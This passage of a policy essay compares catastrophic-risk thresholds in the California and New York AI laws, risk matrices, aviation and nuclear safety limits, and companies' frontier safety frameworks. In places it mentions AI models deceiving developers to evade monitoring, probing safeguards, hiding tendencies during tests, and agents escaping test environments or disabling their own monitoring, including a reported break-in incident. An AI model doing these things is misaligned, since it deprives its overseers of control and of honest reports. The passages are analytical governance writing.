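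The law sets no minimum probability for a "foreseeable and material" risk, so one company could count a 1 in 10,000 chance as material and another could decide it isn't. This vagueness usefully lets the answer depend on how severe the harm would be. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 51 injuries might reasonably be immaterial, but the same chance of extinction would not be. A single 1% cutoff for all harms above the floor would have excluded a 0.5% chance of killing everyone.

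An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a much stricter test of likelihood, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If "probable" means more likely than not, almost no expert estimate of AI catastrophe would meet that test. The legislature then replaced the text, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the result. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

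The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's law. The main differences are in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and must describe their frameworks "in detail". Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also specifies that a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. Otherwise, an embarrassing but harmless incident could meet the $1 billion damage threshold just by lowering a large company's share price.

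In both states, if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody has been hurt. A rise in likelihood is enough by itself. The rule doesn't cover deception during a test designed to elicit it. Whether it would cover something like the Hugging Face break-in could depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether a test of hacking skill counts as a test designed to elicit deception.

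### Risk matrices

The EU Code allows, among other formats, a *risk matrix*, which is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, often a color, and the hazards in red cells get attention first. Companies, hospitals and armies use such grids because they are easy to read.

In his 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs share a cell or a color, even though one hazard may be far worse than the other.

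A matrix can also rank hazards backwards. Suppose we measure probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divide each at 0.5. A hazard is "low" if both numbers are below 0.5, "medium" if one is above and "high" if both are. A flood with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is medium, with an expected loss of 0.09. A fire with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low, but its expected loss is 0.14. Cox showed that if the two numbers always add up to 0.75, as they do here, every hazard in the low cell has a larger expected loss than every hazard in the medium cells, so setting priorities at random would work better than using the matrix. The problem arises when severe hazards tend to be rarer than mild ones, as they usually are.

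The top severity band of a risk matrix causes the most problems for rating catastrophes because it has no upper limit. If the top band starts at 1 million deaths, like the top level of the Delphi scale, an event that kills 1 million people gets the same severity rating as one that kills 1 billion.

| Hazard | Severity band | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 1 million people | Top | 10% | 100,000 |
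| Extinction kills 8 billion people | Top | 1% | 80 million |

Both hazards are in the top severity band, so the pandemic ranks higher because it is more likely. Yet the expected loss from extinction is 800 times as large, even counting only deaths.

The repair is simple. Let each band cover a factor of ten, for both probability and deaths, and *add* the band numbers instead of multiplying them. This works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

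log(*p* × *x*) = log *p* + log *x*

The sum is −1 + 6 = 5 for the pandemic and −2 + 9.9 = 7.9 for extinction. The difference of 2.9 corresponds to the factor of 800. If we round each number down to its band, the totals are 5 and 7, so extinction still ranks first.

Wide bands are easier to defend for likelihood than for severity. If experts can't tell a 0.5% chance from a 5% chance, a matrix loses little information by putting both in one band. But everyone can tell a million deaths from eight billion, so there is no good reason to put them in the same band.

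### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Some industries set a maximum probability for each level of harm. For failures in the systems of a large airliner, American and European regulators use roughly these limits:

| Effect of the failure | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, perhaps with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
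| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure came from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate by 100. A separate rule forbids any design in which a *single* failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable.

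Nuclear regulators have also used existing risks as a yardstick. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for people living next to a reactor, should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. Americans then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal was about 1 in 2 million.

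If we applied the nuclear goal to AI, hardly any published estimate would meet it. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year when spread evenly over the period, or 100 times the nuclear goal. AI could still be acceptable, since it might also save many lives. But someone who finds 0.38% reassuring is applying a much looser standard than nuclear regulators do.

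That goal protects each individual and ignores how many people might die at once. *Societal risk criteria* limit the size of a disaster as well. They draw a line on the FN curve, which shows the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people, and require the curve to stay below it:

frequency of *N* or more deaths ≤ *C* / *N*^*α*

An accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare if *α* is 1, and a hundred times as rare if *α* is 2. The Netherlands has used an *α* of 2 and a *C* of 0.001 for chemical plants. British guidance from 2001 fixes only one point, treating an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 uses almost the same number of casualties but gives no frequency. The table extends the British point into a line with an *α* of 1 and compares it with the Dutch line.

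| Deaths | Yearly limit, *α* = 1 | Yearly limit, *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

A steeper line can make sense, because one huge accident is harder to recover from than many small ones. But officials designed these lines for factories. When we extend them to extinction, as in the last row, the choice of *α* changes the limit by a factor of 80 billion. No one could demonstrate compliance with either limit, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger than the limit itself. Applying the limits literally would forbid advanced AI altogether, along with anything else that could conceivably cause extinction.

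The aviation limits don't transfer well to AI either. Engineers check an airliner against them by measuring how often each part fails and calculating how often several independent parts would fail together, not by testing the airliner for a billion hours. An AI model doesn't have parts with known failure rates, and a thousand copies of one model aren't independent, since an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others. An AI system might also look for weaknesses in a safeguard to get around it, which a mechanical part such as a valve doesn't do.

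The ban on single points of failure could carry over to AI more easily, because developers can apply it without estimating a probability. A developer could require that no single broken safeguard, such as a misconfigured test environment or a faulty monitoring program, be enough to let an AI agent escape. Checking that the safeguards are independent would still be difficult.

### What companies promise

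At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, their own rules for identifying and managing severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They adapted their 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

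Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies have written down, which may be more or less careful than what they do. Aviation, where safety practices developed over decades, is also a demanding standard for a young industry. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

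On likelihood, the result was unanimous. None of the 12 companies stated what probability of a catastrophe it would accept. Several described the severity:

| Company | What its framework contained |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI | For misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Nothing comparable for loss of control |
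| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent, such as widespread damage from automated fraud |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition. No acceptance criteria for misaligned AI |
| NVIDIA | A formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability", with no link to specific scenarios |

Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to express the risk they would accept as severity multiplied by probability. That would be better than stating no limit, but, as Kaplan and Garrick warned, frequent small accidents and a rare catastrophe can produce the same number. It would be better for companies to set a maximum probability for each of a few points on a risk curve.

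Loss of control was also the weakest area for safeguards, with a median score of 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. For example, OpenAI listed properties that a safe model should have, but no test that would show a model has them.

### Why companies use capability thresholds

Most frameworks are sets of if-then rules. If a model can do some dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it continues. One of OpenAI's thresholds concerns AI that improves AI. A model crosses it if it helps produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

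Capability tests are attractive because companies can run them before anyone gets hurt. They can give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds, but they have no test that measures the probability of a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues suggest that risk analysis scored badly partly because the necessary methods may not exist yet, whereas companies could already copy boards, auditors and risk officers from banks.

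But a capability is closer to a hazard than to a risk, because the danger from a model that can design a virus also depends on how many people want such a virus, how many can get access to the model, and how well its safeguards work. Only two of the 12 frameworks scored above 10% for tracking these outside conditions. A threshold also doesn't show how much risk the company has accepted. If two companies both stop at "meaningful help with biological weapons", one may be tolerating a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and the other 1 in 100,000, and neither has to disclose that figure.

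The risks that companies accept without saying so also add up. If each of 12 companies accepted an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 11% a year. Several frameworks make this worse by measuring risk relative to competitors. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI assessed, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk. Each company in turn may add only a little, while the total risk keeps growing.

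Companies also revise their frameworks. In 2025 Google DeepMind replaced a threshold that used a doubling in the pace of AI research as an example. The new threshold refers only to "substantially" faster progress. In the same year xAI changed many statements of what it *would* do to statements of what it *may* do. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its policy and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Stelling and colleagues, whose scores don't cover that version, note that Anthropic explained its reasons at length and the other two companies did not.

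The California and New York laws allow such changes, provided that the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it can fairly easily replace that framework with a weaker one.

### Proposals for explicit limits

In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who study AI governance, proposed a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. Companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable, expressed as the probability of a given harm. They would then use that limit to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for everyday decisions.

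These invented numbers show how a company could derive a capability threshold from a risk limit. The company decides that its model may cause at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. It believes that ten groups a year will try. The model can then give each group at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and the company can design a test around that figure. If tests suggest that a new model would give each group a 1 in 50,000 chance, the total is 1 in 5,000, which is too high. Safeguards that stop three in four attempts reduce the total to 1 in 20,000, so the company can proceed. If the number of groups rises to 100, the threshold has to fall to 1 in a million, even though the model hasn't changed. If the company hadn't derived the threshold from a risk limit, it couldn't tell from the threshold that a change was needed.

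Nobody yet knows how to measure these probabilities. The figure of ten groups is a guess, and so is their chance of success. The inputs for loss of control are even harder to estimate, because they include how often a future system will try to escape and whether it will hide this tendency during tests. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" as a research priority for biological and chemical weapons, even though those scenarios are better understood.

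This is a strong objection to using a number alone to decide whether a company may release a model, but a weaker one to writing the number down. A company that sets a capability threshold has already guessed that the risk below it is tolerable, and outsiders can criticize that guess only if the company discloses it.

A numerical limit can also lead people to assume they have met it, as NASA's managers seem to have done before the *Challenger* launch. A company that may release a model only if the risk is below 1 in 10,000 has a similar incentive to estimate the risk as just below that limit. People who don't profit from the release should therefore make or at least check the estimate, and publish a range with their reasons.

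Nuclear regulators have a partial workaround for the same problem. Deaths from reactor accidents are too rare to count, so the US commission also limits the chance of damage to the reactor core, to about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Core damage usually kills nobody, but most of the worst accidents begin with it, and it has happened often enough to check the calculations. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years.

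For AI, the equivalent might be an agent that breaks out of its test environment or disables its own monitoring. A regulator could limit how often this happens per million hours of operation, and auditors could count the cases. The count would be imperfect, since nobody knows what fraction of escapes could lead to a catastrophe, and a more capable system might escape without being noticed. Companies would also be tempted to define "escape" narrowly. But the count would give regulators a measurable likelihood, which no current AI rule requires.
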